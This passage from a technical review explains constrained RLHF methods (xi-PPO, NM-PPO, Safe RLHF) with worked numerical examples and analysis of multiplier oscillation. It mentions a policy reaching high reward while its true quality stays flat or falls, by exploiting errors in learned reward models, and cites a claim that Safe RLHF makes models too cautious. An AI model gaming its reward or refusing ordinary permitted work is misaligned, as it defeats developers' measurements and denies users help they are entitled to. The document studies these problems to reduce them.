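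Adaptive weights have a clear advantage when training runs longer than planned. The best fixed weights depend on the length of the run, because they have to bring the rewards to the right level when training stops. In runs three times the standard length, with three seeds per method, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. But in one of the three ξ-PPO runs, the METEOR score dropped below its threshold after about twice the standard length, and the evaluation score fell with it.

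### Searching for the thresholds in one run

Ten preliminary runs and a final one take 1.4 million training steps in total. To avoid training for that long, Moskovitz and colleagues built a version, NM-PPO, that uses the Nelder-Mead algorithm to search for the proxy points during training. The algorithm needs only the evaluation scores and no gradients.

For two rewards, the algorithm maintains a triangle whose corners are pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO trains a model toward each pair, and the researchers evaluate the model once its rewards reach the thresholds. The algorithm then reflects the worst corner through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the worst pair is 0.20 for METEOR and 0.44 for intent, and the others are (0.21, 0.47) and (0.22, 0.45). Their midpoint is (0.215, 0.46), so the next pair to try is (0.23, 0.48). If the new pair is the best so far, the algorithm goes further in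 the same direction. If it is poor, the algorithm tries a point closer to the midpoint, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle toward the best corner.

NM-PPO reached strong evaluation scores in a single run of 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of the steps used to tune and train PPO. In some runs, the search settled on a local maximum instead of the best point. The algorithm also evaluates the model only when it reaches each pair, so it sometimes missed a better policy on the way from one pair to the next.

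The search was easier on this task than it might be elsewhere. The range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first triangle could already contain a good pair, as the paper acknowledges. The search also started near the original model's scores, because random starting points often led to combinations that the policy could not reach. In another test with three rewards and three seeds, NM-PPO again beat PPO with a third of the training steps. The third reward was BLEU, which is also part of the paper's evaluation score, so this test is weaker evidence about overoptimization than the main one.

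### A retest with a 7-billion-parameter model

Dai and colleagues tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to modern RLHF, with the chat model Alpaca-7B as the policy. The gold model was based on Llama 3 8B and trained on 57,000 preference pairs. It labelled 30,000 examples, which the researchers used to train proxy models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. There was only one reward, so correlation between rewards could not cause problems. The researchers found its proxy point in several PPO runs and used the most conservative value as the threshold.

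ξ-PPO kept the proxy score near the threshold, as intended, but the gold score continued to change. The proxy score alone may therefore not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. Dai and colleagues also observed the instability that is typical of Lagrangian methods.

A proxy point is measured along one particular course of training. Moskovitz and colleagues found theirs in runs that maximised the rewards without a KL penalty, and ξ-PPO then approached the same values along a different course. Policies with the same proxy score can differ widely in true quality. A policy held at the threshold can still move among them, for example by replacing good responses with overrated ones while keeping the same average score. A threshold that was right when the policy first reached it can therefore become wrong later, and only new ground-truth evaluations would detect this.

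Those evaluations are the most demanding part of the approach. Moskovitz and colleagues evaluated each preliminary run 20 times. With only 5 evaluations per run, the surface kept its basic shape and its highest point stayed in the same area, but ten runs would still require 50 rounds of evaluation. This is quick with automatic metrics, but a developer using human raters might prefer to have them make new comparisons for the reward model instead.

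Dai and colleagues compared ξ-PPO with several alternatives, including their own method, so their comparison is not independent. They also tested an ensemble of four reward models, an approach they took from Coste and colleagues. The policy's reward is either the lowest of the four scores or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. The lowest score is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 1.5, so the policy gains little from one model's error. Overoptimization still occurred with the ensembles in these experiments. Four models trained on the same data can all overrate the same unfamiliar response, and neither formula corrects an error that all four share.

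Dai and colleagues' own method detects unfamiliar responses directly. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy chooses a token that almost never occurs in that context, the algorithm gives that choice the lowest possible value. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained no such tokens, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, when they did. The method reached the highest gold scores with all three proxies and avoided overoptimization at divergences where KL penalties failed.

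These accuracy figures help explain why neither a KL budget nor a reward threshold sets the right limit. The reward model's reliability depends on how far the text is from its own training data, which KL divergence from the reference policy does not measure. A policy can move far from the reference policy and still write text that the reward model scores accurately, and a few unfamiliar tokens can be enough to make the scores unreliable.

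## Safe RLHF: a multiplier between helpfulness and harmlessness

The multipliers in ξ-PPO keep a reward at a useful level. A multiplier can also hold down something that developers don't want at all, such as harmful text. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a chat model to be as helpful as possible while a multiplier kept its average harmfulness below a limit. To their knowledge, this was the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains agents under constraints. (The paper is separate from the 2025 retest of ξ-PPO, whose first author has the same surname.)

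### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other gives detailed advice. An annotator who can state only one overall preference has to decide how much harm a given amount of helpfulness is worth, and each annotator may decide differently. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately:

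1. They labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category.
2. They ranked responses to the same prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness.

In the example, the detailed advice ranks higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness.

Labeling helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers themselves also checked at least 10% of the labels. They agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but with fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

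### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. Rankings alone would leave the cost model's zero point arbitrary, so Dai and colleagues train it on the safety labels as well. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

−log σ(c(y_w) − c(y_l)) − log σ(s_w·c(y_w)) − log σ(s_l·c(y_l))

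where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which rewards the cost model for giving the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two reward it for putting unsafe responses above 0 and safe ones below.

For example, if an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the three loss terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but gives the safe response a cost of 2, which raises the total loss to 2.18. Training therefore pushes the boundary between safe and unsafe responses back to 0.

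The labels also fit the Bradley-Terry formula if each one is treated as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An unsafe response is more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe response less so. On this reading, σ(c) is roughly the probability that a crowdworker would label the response unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and 5% at a cost of −3.

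On the first round of data, a cost model trained only on the harmlessness rankings correctly predicted 69.5% of rankings and 55.4% of safety labels. Its costs for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Training on the safety labels as well raised the accuracies to 74.5% and 95.6%, respectively.

The boundary was less accurate in later rounds, when the cost models classified 84.5% and then 85.9% of responses correctly. By the third round, only about 11% of the responses in the training pairs were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, labeling every response safe would have been about 89% accurate. Ranking accuracy stayed near 75%, so the third cost model could still compare responses, but its zero point probably matched people's safety judgments less reliably.

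### From every response to the average

The original aim was a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. As in the constrained problem from the background section, Dai and colleagues settle for a limit on the mean:

E[c] + d ≤ 0, or equivalently E[c] ≤ b with b = −d

Safe RLHF uses d to control how often the model produces harmful responses. With d = 3, the limit b is −3, so the average response must be well inside the safe region.

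This margin only partly compensates for constraining the average cost instead of the cost of each response. If 80% of responses have a cost of −6 and the other 20% are clearly harmful, with a cost of +9, the mean is still −3. Lowering the cost of the safe responses from −6 to −7 would reduce the mean further without changing the harmful ones. Human checks of the trained model's responses are therefore better evidence of safety than a satisfied constraint.

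### The policy step

The policy step needs an advantage for reward, A_r, and one for cost, A_c. Apart from the effect of PPO's clipping, the policy trains on the combined advantage

A = (A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, reward and cost each get a weight of one half. If a choice has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, the combined advantage is 0.5 and the policy becomes more likely to make that choice. At λ = 4, the combined advantage is −0.4 and the policy becomes less likely to make it. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a large multiplier changes the direction of the update without making it many times larger.

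The normalisation also affects the KL penalty. In the first version of the paper, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), half of the penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost. Writing k for the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference policy, the two signals are r − (β/2)·k and c + (β/2)·k. Combining them gives

(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·k

The factor 1 + λ cancels in the last term, so the KL penalty has a weight of β/2 whatever λ is. The reward's weight does shrink as λ grows. With β = 0.1, the value in all three rounds, the weights are:

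| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Weight on KL | KL weight relative to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In the ordinary Lagrangian, the KL weight relative to reward is β at any λ. In Safe RLHF it is (β/2)·(1 + λ), so when harmfulness raises λ, the pull toward the reference model also gets stronger. If λ settles, the policy solves the constrained problem for a KL coefficient that depends on λ itself, rather than one the developers chose beforehand. The 2024 version of the paper uses the full β in both signals, which doubles every number in the last two columns but doesn't change the pattern.

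The loss also contains a supervised term that trains the model to reproduce responses from its original instruction data. The normalisation doesn't apply to this term either, so it too gains weight relative to reward as λ rises.

The paper's printed clipping formula is flawed because it clips the reward and cost objectives separately and then subtracts the second from the first. Suppose a choice has a cost advantage of 1 and the policy has already halved its probability, so q = 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the cost objective is min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5, which is unclipped, so the gradient keeps lowering q. Ordinary PPO would have stopped lowering q at 0.9. Combining the two advantages before clipping, as one would for a single reward, avoids this problem.

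### The multiplier step

The multiplier follows the violation of the constraint, but the rule updates its logarithm:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(E[c] − b)

This is gradient ascent on λ·(E[c] − b) with respect to ln λ. The derivative is also λ·(E[c] − b), which is why the update has an extra factor of λ.

For example, let λ = 1, α = 0.04 and b = −3, and suppose the mean cost is −2. The average response is on the safe side of 0, but its cost exceeds the limit by 1. The logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.04, so λ becomes e^0.04 ≈ 1.04. In the next policy step, the weight on cost rises from 50% to 51%.

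The ordinary dual update, given in *Lagrangian Methods* in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, would also give 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. The logarithmic rule takes larger steps than the ordinary one when λ is above 1 and smaller steps when λ is below 1, which affects how readily λ oscillates. It also keeps λ above zero, so harmlessness always has some weight.

A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean cost, so Dai and colleagues use a moving average of the cost model's outputs. Their list of settings doesn't include the length of the average, a cap on λ or a delay before the first update. A launch script with a copyright notice from PKU-Alignment, the group that publishes the Safe RLHF code, has options for all three. It sets:

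- an averaging window of 128 costs, which covers eight batches if training runs on one GPU with 16 responses per batch;
- a maximum λ of 5, at which cost has five sixths of the combined weight;
- a delay of 0 steps, so λ can change from the start.

The script does not reproduce the published experiment. For example, it uses a step size α of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, while the paper lists α as 0.01 or 0.04 and β as 0.1. The script also caps λ, so the method in practice can include a cap that the paper's update rule lacks. The cap prevents λ from rising forever when the limit cannot be met, but the policy may then violate the constraint permanently.

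### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts. Over three rounds they produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected new responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also *red-teamed* the model, deliberately looking for prompts that made it produce harmful text.

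| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit b | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the supervised term | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Of these, from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | 44% | 21% | 6% |

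Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the gains correspond to these win rates against Alpaca-7B:

| Quality | Judge | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
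|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | Humans | +364 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | +238 | 80% |

These are large gains on both measures, and the human and GPT-4 evaluations broadly agree. For harmlessness, the human results are cleaner, because GPT-4's instructions also called for more helpful information once a response was safe. The evaluation set consists of prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. It is therefore a good test of how a model handles risky questions, but a much weaker test of ordinary use.

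### New data, red-teaming and the multiplier

The fall from 53% to 2% resulted from the whole three-round process. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the prompts, the preference data, the reward and cost models, the cost limit and the weight on the supervised term. They also reset the reference policy to the previous round's model, so total drift could accumulate. They did not run the same three rounds with a fixed λ, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from adapting it.

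The share of unsafe responses in each round's labelled pairs is a rough measure of progress, because the responses came from the latest model. About 51% were unsafe in the first round, when the responses came from Alpaca-7B. The share fell to 30% in the second round and 11% in the third. The number of safety prompts that the model still handled badly also fell, from 3,491 to 1,500 and then 942, while the researchers added red-team prompts designed to be difficult. Because the prompts changed, the figures are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that one round of training with a multiplier left many harmful responses and that the later rounds removed most of them.

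Dai and colleagues credit red-teaming with some of the improvement in harmlessness. For example, when a red-teamer asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, the model declined to answer but discussed the merits of knives and guns. Beaver-v3 refused without giving such details. The researchers regard half-refusals like Beaver-v1's as an intermediate state that arises while a model is becoming both more helpful and more harmless. A higher λ discourages such responses only if the cost model recognises them as harmful, and labelled examples are the most direct way to teach it to do so.

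In the third round, the models' responses moved toward higher reward while most remained harmless. The paper attributes this to the multiplier, which puts less weight on cost once the model is safe enough. The rule should have this effect, so the explanation may well be right. But the third round also had a lower supervised weight, an extra pass over the prompts and many more prompts that the model could already answer safely. Any of these could have shifted training toward helpfulness.

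Two smaller experiments test other parts of the method. In one, the researchers used ordinary RLHF to train a model on crowdworkers' overall preferences between the first round's responses. The model became much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. In the other, they replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, and harmlessness again improved much less. These results support labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately and training the cost model on both rankings and safety labels. Neither experiment tests whether the weight should change during training.

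### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested λ most directly by replacing it with a constant, ν. They trained models on the single reward r − ν·c, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

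This is surprising if one takes the theory at face value. Under Slater's condition, strong duality guarantees that a right multiplier, λ*, exists. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, also give an upper bound on it:

λ* ≤ (objective of the best constrained policy − objective of a safe policy) / (margin by which the safe policy beats the limit)

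where the objective is mean reward minus the KL penalty. In the three-response example from the background section, always answering A is a safe policy. Its objective is −0.51 and its mean cost is 1 below the limit. The best constrained policy has an objective of 1.10, so λ* can be at most 1.61. The actual value is 0.348.

Wachi and colleagues warn against assuming that a fixed multiplier always works, a mistake known as the *scalarization fallacy*. Without a KL penalty, for instance, responses B and C in the example tie at λ = 2/3, so a policy trained at that weight could always give B or always give C. A KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each weight. In the ideal problem, a run with a constant weight of λ* would therefore end at the same policy as a successful adaptive run, regardless of how λ changed during the adaptive run.

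A coarse set of weights can still miss λ*. Testing the same seven values in the three-response example, with β = 1 and a cost limit of 0, gives:

| Weight on cost | Mean reward | Mean cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.74 | No |
| 0.348 (λ*) | 1.38 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | −0.28 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.74 | −0.80 | Yes |

Of the seven weights tested, 0.5 earns the most reward while meeting the limit, but it earns 16% less than λ*. The higher weights also meet the limit but earn even less. An adaptive rule would find λ* and beat every tested weight that meets the limit, but only because the seven values did not include 0.348.

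That explanation only partly accounts for the real experiment. Fixed weights form a curve along which helpfulness falls as harmlessness rises, so an untried weight between 1 and 2 should give results between theirs. It could be a better compromise than either, but it should not do much better than both on both measures. If Safe RLHF really lies beyond the curve, as Dai and colleagues conclude, something other than a gap in the sweep must have helped it.

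One possible advantage of an adaptive λ over a fixed weight is that it changes during training. In practice, training stops early, and the reward and cost models are reliable only over a certain range, so the order in which a policy learns things can matter. A high λ might remove the worst responses early on, and a lower one might then allow more helpful answers. A fixed weight penalizes cost equally throughout, even after the model has become safe.

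The paper illustrates this with a plot of λ and the moving average of cost over about 300 steps of Beaver-v1's training. The λ axis goes up to 6 and the cost axis goes from 2 down to −6, which suggests that λ rose to several times its initial value of 1 and that the average cost fell well below that round's limit of 0. Dai and colleagues cite the plot as evidence that λ shrinks once the model satisfies the constraint. At the constrained optimum, the mean cost equals the limit unless λ is zero. A run whose mean cost is far below the limit while λ is still positive has not reached that optimum, so the theory about the right weight doesn't describe it well.

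Other differences between the runs could also explain the result. At the same ratio of cost to reward, Safe RLHF's normalisation makes its KL penalty stronger relative to reward. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary RLHF formula, their KL weight relative to reward was 0.1 for every ν. With λ = 3, Safe RLHF's would be 0.2, or 0.4 by the formula in the later version. The weight on the supervised term differs in the same way. In that case, a fixed weight of 3 would give a different training objective from Safe RLHF with λ frozen at 3. The fixed-weight policy would be freer to drift from the reference policy and might exploit the learned reward and cost models more.

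The choice of checkpoint also matters. For every method, the researchers evaluated models from different steps of a run, using human judgments on a small test set together with learned reward and cost models, and kept one that had trained enough without overoptimizing. Using the same procedure for every method is only partly fair, because a run in which λ varies passes through many balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing its best checkpoint therefore also means choosing among weights, whereas a fixed-weight run offers checkpoints at only one weight. The paper also reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, so chance could account for part of the gap.

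A few additional runs could have separated these explanations:

- A run with λ frozen at its final value would test whether finding the right weight is enough. It would need the same normalisation and the same KL and supervised terms.
- A run that replayed the recorded path of λ, without responding to the measured cost, would test whether a changing weight helps even without feedback.
- More weights between 0.5 and 5, each with several seeds, would show where the curve really lies.

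The existing evidence shows only that one adaptive run balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed-weight runs. This weakly supports the claim that the weight has to change during training to get that result.

Finding the weight automatically is useful, although it saves less computation than it may seem to. One round of training took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs, so seven runs would take three to six days. Collecting and checking the labels for one round took about three weeks. A developer who has already paid for the labels could therefore reasonably run a finer sweep. Having people evaluate every model in the sweep would add to the expense, and the developer would have to repeat the search whenever the reward or cost model changed.

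Safe RLHF also has settings to choose. Dai and colleagues used two different values for each of b, the initial λ and α. The limit is easier to interpret than a fixed weight because it is on a scale where 0 is the boundary of safety. But a person still had to decide that 0 was too lenient after the first round and −3 was better.

### Results with newer models

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained three newer base models with Safe RLHF and several other methods. One of these was Reward Soup, which trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then merges their parameters. It has no multiplier. GPT-4o rated the responses, with higher scores being better:

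| Base model | Safe RLHF: helpful | Safe RLHF: harmless | Reward Soup: helpful | Reward Soup: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.36 | 7.48 | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.94 | 8.44 | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.40 | 8.47 | 4.90 | 8.70 |

Safe RLHF led only in helpfulness on Llama 3.1 8B, by a small margin. On Mistral its helpfulness was much lower, and Liang and colleagues think the method tends to make models too cautious.

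They also measured mean cost with a cost model from the original project, which gave −5.0 and −5.4 for the two Llama models but −1.7 for Mistral. If all three runs had the same limit and the multiplier had settled at a positive value in each, the mean costs on the training prompts should have been about equal. The evaluation used other prompts, so the spread only weakly suggests that some runs had not settled.

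Liang and colleagues were comparing Safe RLHF with their own method and may not have tuned Safe RLHF as carefully as its inventors did. Dai and colleagues adjusted the limit, the initial λ and the step size between rounds on a single base model, so one set of values may not suit three different base models.

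## Why multipliers oscillate in language model training

Some of the multipliers described so far had trouble settling. All-PPO's swung widely, and ξ-PPO was unstable in the retest with a larger model. *Multiplier oscillation* is a repeated overshoot: the multiplier and the quantity it constrains swing around their balance point, first too high and then too low. Three other patterns can look similar on a plot of λ:

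- Sampling noise makes λ jitter, because every batch gives a slightly different estimate of the mean cost. Larger batches reduce the jitter but leave a true oscillation almost unchanged.
- In a healthy run, λ often rises while the model violates the limit, then falls to its balance point once the model complies. One such rise and fall is not an oscillation.
- In divergence, λ never settles into a range. Its swings may keep growing, or it may rise steadily because the model cannot meet the limit at all.

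### Delay between the multiplier and the model

A multiplier λ adds up past violations, so it rises for as long as the cost is above the limit. It stops rising only when the cost reaches the limit, and by then it is usually too high. The model is still responding to the earlier increases, so the cost keeps falling. λ starts to fall, but it stays above its balance point for a while and pushes the cost down further. Later the cost overshoots the limit in the other direction for the same reason.

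If the model adapted fully to each new λ, a modest step size would prevent oscillation. In the three-response example from the background section, λ approached 0.348 in ever smaller steps without overshooting. But a real language model needs many small updates to adapt.

The KL controller, where β is the multiplier, is a simple example. Its gain K is 0.1, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, but the model of the policy is invented. The policy settles at a divergence proportional to 1/β², as in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards. After each update, the policy closes a fraction 1/τ of the gap between its current divergence and that value, so τ is the lag, measured in updates.

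Let z be the difference between log β and its correct value. For small z, the relative error in the settled divergence is −2z. The measured error e follows this value with a lag, and the controller changes z by K·e per update. Treating the updates as continuous gives

τ·z″ + z′ + 2K·z = 0

The solutions have the form e^(st), where τs² + s + 2K = 0. They oscillate when 8Kτ is greater than 1, so for K = 0.1 they oscillate when the lag τ is above 1.25 updates. The *damping ratio* measures how quickly the swings die out. There is no oscillation when it is 1 or above, and the swings never die out when it is 0.

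| Gain K | Lag τ (updates) | Damping ratio | Period (updates) | Swing left after one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.12 | no oscillation | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.35 | 47 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 | 141 | 49% |
| 0.0128 | 100 | 0.31 | 413 | 13% |

The last row uses the lower gain from TRL's old default settings, which damps the swings better but makes them much slower. One oscillation takes longer than the default run of 157 updates, so it would look like a trend on a plot.

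The controller also clips the relative error at 0.2, which makes large swings smaller and slower. Suppose the target is 8 nats, the lag is 100 updates and β starts at the right value. Because the divergence starts at 0, the controller lowers β to about 44% of that value. The divergence peaks at about 12.6 nats after 75 updates and drops to about 5.8 nats after 200. Without the clip, it would first peak at about 14.5 nats, after only 34 updates. The clip has no effect on errors below 20%, so small swings follow the table.

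### Runaway and near-standstill in Safe RLHF's rule

Safe RLHF's rule adds α·λ·(E[c] − b) to ln λ, so its speed depends on λ itself. For small steps, this is the same as lowering 1/λ by α times the violation, whatever λ is. The consequences are easiest to see if the model does not respond at all. With α = 0.04, a starting value of 1 and a steady violation of 1, the approximation has λ reaching infinity after 25 steps. The exact rule takes slightly longer:

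| Step | λ | Share of weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 62% |
| 20 | 4.37 | 81% |
| 25 | 18.3 | 95% |
| 27 | 176 | 99% |
| 28 | about 200,000 | almost 100% |

The explosion in λ changes little for the policy, because the normalisation by 1 + λ limits the weight on cost to 100%. The sudden drop in λ when the violation ends is more dangerous. If the mean cost falls to 1 below the limit at step 27, the rule subtracts 7 from ln λ in a single step. λ drops from 176 to 0.15, and the weight on helpfulness jumps from almost zero to 87%. λ would then take about 140 steps with a violation of 1 to return to 1.

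Low values of λ cause the opposite problem. Starting from 1, if the mean cost stays 1 below the limit for 1,000 steps, λ falls to 0.024. If the mean cost then rose to 1 above the limit, λ would take another 1,000 steps to return to 1. Safe RLHF's rounds are shorter than 1,000 steps and reset λ at the start, but 300 steps at 1 below the limit would still reduce λ to 0.077.

A cap on λ prevents the runaway. With the maximum of 5 in PKU-Alignment's launch script and the same α, a cost 1 below the limit can lower λ by at most 18% in one step. A lower α slows both increases and decreases in λ. With the 0.01 that Dai and colleagues used in their first round, a violation of 1 would take about 80 steps to raise λ from 1 to 5.

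### Last iterate and average

Oscillation can occur even without a special update rule or a slow model. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a *bilinear* problem, in which one side maximises and the other minimises a product. With one variable on each side, the objective is σ·x·y. (This σ is a fixed number that sets how strongly the two sides interact.) The variable x, which stands for the model, tries to raise the objective, and y, which stands for the multiplier, tries to lower it. The saddle point is x = y = 0. Each update changes both:

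x ← x + α·σ·y and y ← y − α·σ·x

Each step is at right angles to the line from the saddle point to the current position, so by Pythagoras' theorem it multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + α²σ²), which is greater than 1. In the paper's terms, the update matrix has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ, and the imaginary part corresponds to rotation. The pair (x, y) therefore spirals outward, however small the step size.

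The average behaves differently, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. This table starts at a distance of 1 with ασ = 0.1, so one revolution takes 63 steps:

| Steps | Distance of last iterate | Distance of average |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.06 |
| 126 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| 630 | 23.0 | 0.35 |

With a fixed step size, the spiral eventually grows so large that even the average drifts away from the saddle point. For the average to converge, the step size must be smaller in longer runs. If ασ = 1/√T for a run of T steps, the last iterate of a long run ends about 1.65 times as far from the saddle point as it started, while the average is within about 2.65/√T times the starting distance. This bound is 0.27 times the starting distance for a run of 100 steps and 0.027 times for a run of 10,000.

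The difference between the average and the last iterate matters because developers normally deploy the last iterate, the model as it stands when training ends. Suppose the limit on mean cost is 0 and a model's mean cost swings between −3 and +3, averaging 0 over training. The average satisfies the constraint, but a developer who stops at the wrong moment releases a model with a mean cost of +3. Averaging the network's parameters over training may not fix this, because the average that satisfies the constraint is taken over the policies' behaviour. Reproducing that average exactly would mean keeping every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each prompt.

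Du and colleagues prove a guarantee of this averaged kind for their primal-dual version of DPO. The algorithm trains K policies in turn and returns one at random, so the guarantee does not cover the K-th policy in particular. The multiplier's step size and part of the bound on the constraint violation both shrink with 1/√K. The rest of the bound accounts for errors in the learned rewards and costs and in the estimate of the mean cost.

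### Damping from the KL penalty

The bilinear problem overstates the difficulty of constrained RLHF because it has no KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty damps the policy's oscillations by pulling it toward the reference policy. Li and colleagues note that the penalty makes the problem strongly concave in the policy, but that λ still enters linearly and has no such damping. They say standard methods may therefore still fail to converge in the last iterate.

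They test this on a toy problem with one prompt and two possible responses. The first response has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The mean safety score must be at least 0, so the policy may choose the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already chooses it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference policy, and the right multiplier is 1. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, the standard method oscillates and never settles.

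Whether it settles depends on the step size, however. Linearising the problem around its solution, with both variables updated at once, shows that the swings shrink if

(step size of λ) × 0.21 < β

The factor 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the rate at which the first response's probability changes with its log-odds. With a step size of 0.6 for λ, the left side is 0.126, which exceeds 0.05, and the distance from the solution grows by about 2.3% per iteration. The toy problem thus shows that the standard method can fail with a KL penalty, although any step size below 0.24 for λ would make it converge near the solution.

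The order of the updates also matters. If the multiplier update uses the policy's new safety score instead of the previous one, the same calculation predicts that the distance shrinks by about 1.5% per iteration, even with a step size of 0.6. Moving averages of past costs have the opposite effect, because they make the multiplier respond to even older policies.

A small β is risky under this condition because a weak KL penalty lets a given change in λ move the policy further and makes the policy take longer to settle. With no penalty, the left side of the condition is always larger than the right. In the KL controller, β is itself the adaptive weight, so the damping varies during the oscillations and is weakest when β is too low.

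### Noise, prompts and short runs

Language model training makes oscillation harder to detect and control, partly because mean costs are noisy. If the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 5, the mean of 128 responses has a standard error of 0.44. With α = 0.04 and λ near 1, that noise moves λ by about 1.8% per step. Over 100 independent batches, these movements add up to about 18%, unless changes in the model's behavior pull λ back. This drift can look like a slow oscillation even though it has no regular period.

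A moving average reduces the noise but adds delay. Averaging over the last eight batches gives a measurement that is 3.5 batches old on average. This delay matters little if the model takes 100 updates to adapt, but it matters a lot if the model takes only five.

The cost estimates in Du and colleagues' theoretical algorithm are another source of noise. Several people judge whether a response is safe, and the algorithm converts the share who call it unsafe into a cost with the inverse of the logistic function. If nine out of ten people call a response unsafe, the estimated cost is 2.2, but if all ten do, it is infinite. The algorithm keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum, which limits the effect of one extreme estimate. In their experiments, Du and colleagues used a cost model instead of asking people.

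The mean cost also depends on the prompts. Suppose a model has a mean cost of −6 on ordinary prompts and +2 on risky ones. If a quarter of the prompts are risky, the overall mean is −4, which meets a limit of −3. If half are risky, the same model has a mean of −2 and violates the limit. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts at the start of each round, so the right multiplier may have changed between rounds. Within a round, if risky prompts were unevenly spread through the data and every pass used the same order, λ would rise and fall regularly. Shuffling the prompts would remove this pattern but not an oscillation caused by delay.

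PPO's value functions add to the lag. They learn from responses that earlier policies produced, so their predictions are out of date whenever the policy changes quickly. Safe RLHF limits the lag by computing separate advantages for reward and cost, so a change in λ alters only how the algorithm combines them. A single value function trained to predict r − λc would become inaccurate whenever λ changed.

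Training runs also contain few updates. The λ curve published in Safe RLHF covers about 300 steps. With the first round's α of 0.01, λ would take about 160 steps to rise from 1 to 5 and return to 1 if the cost were 1 above the limit on the way up and 1 below it on the way down. At that rate, 300 steps would fit fewer than two cycles, too few to tell whether the swings are shrinking.

### Published measurements

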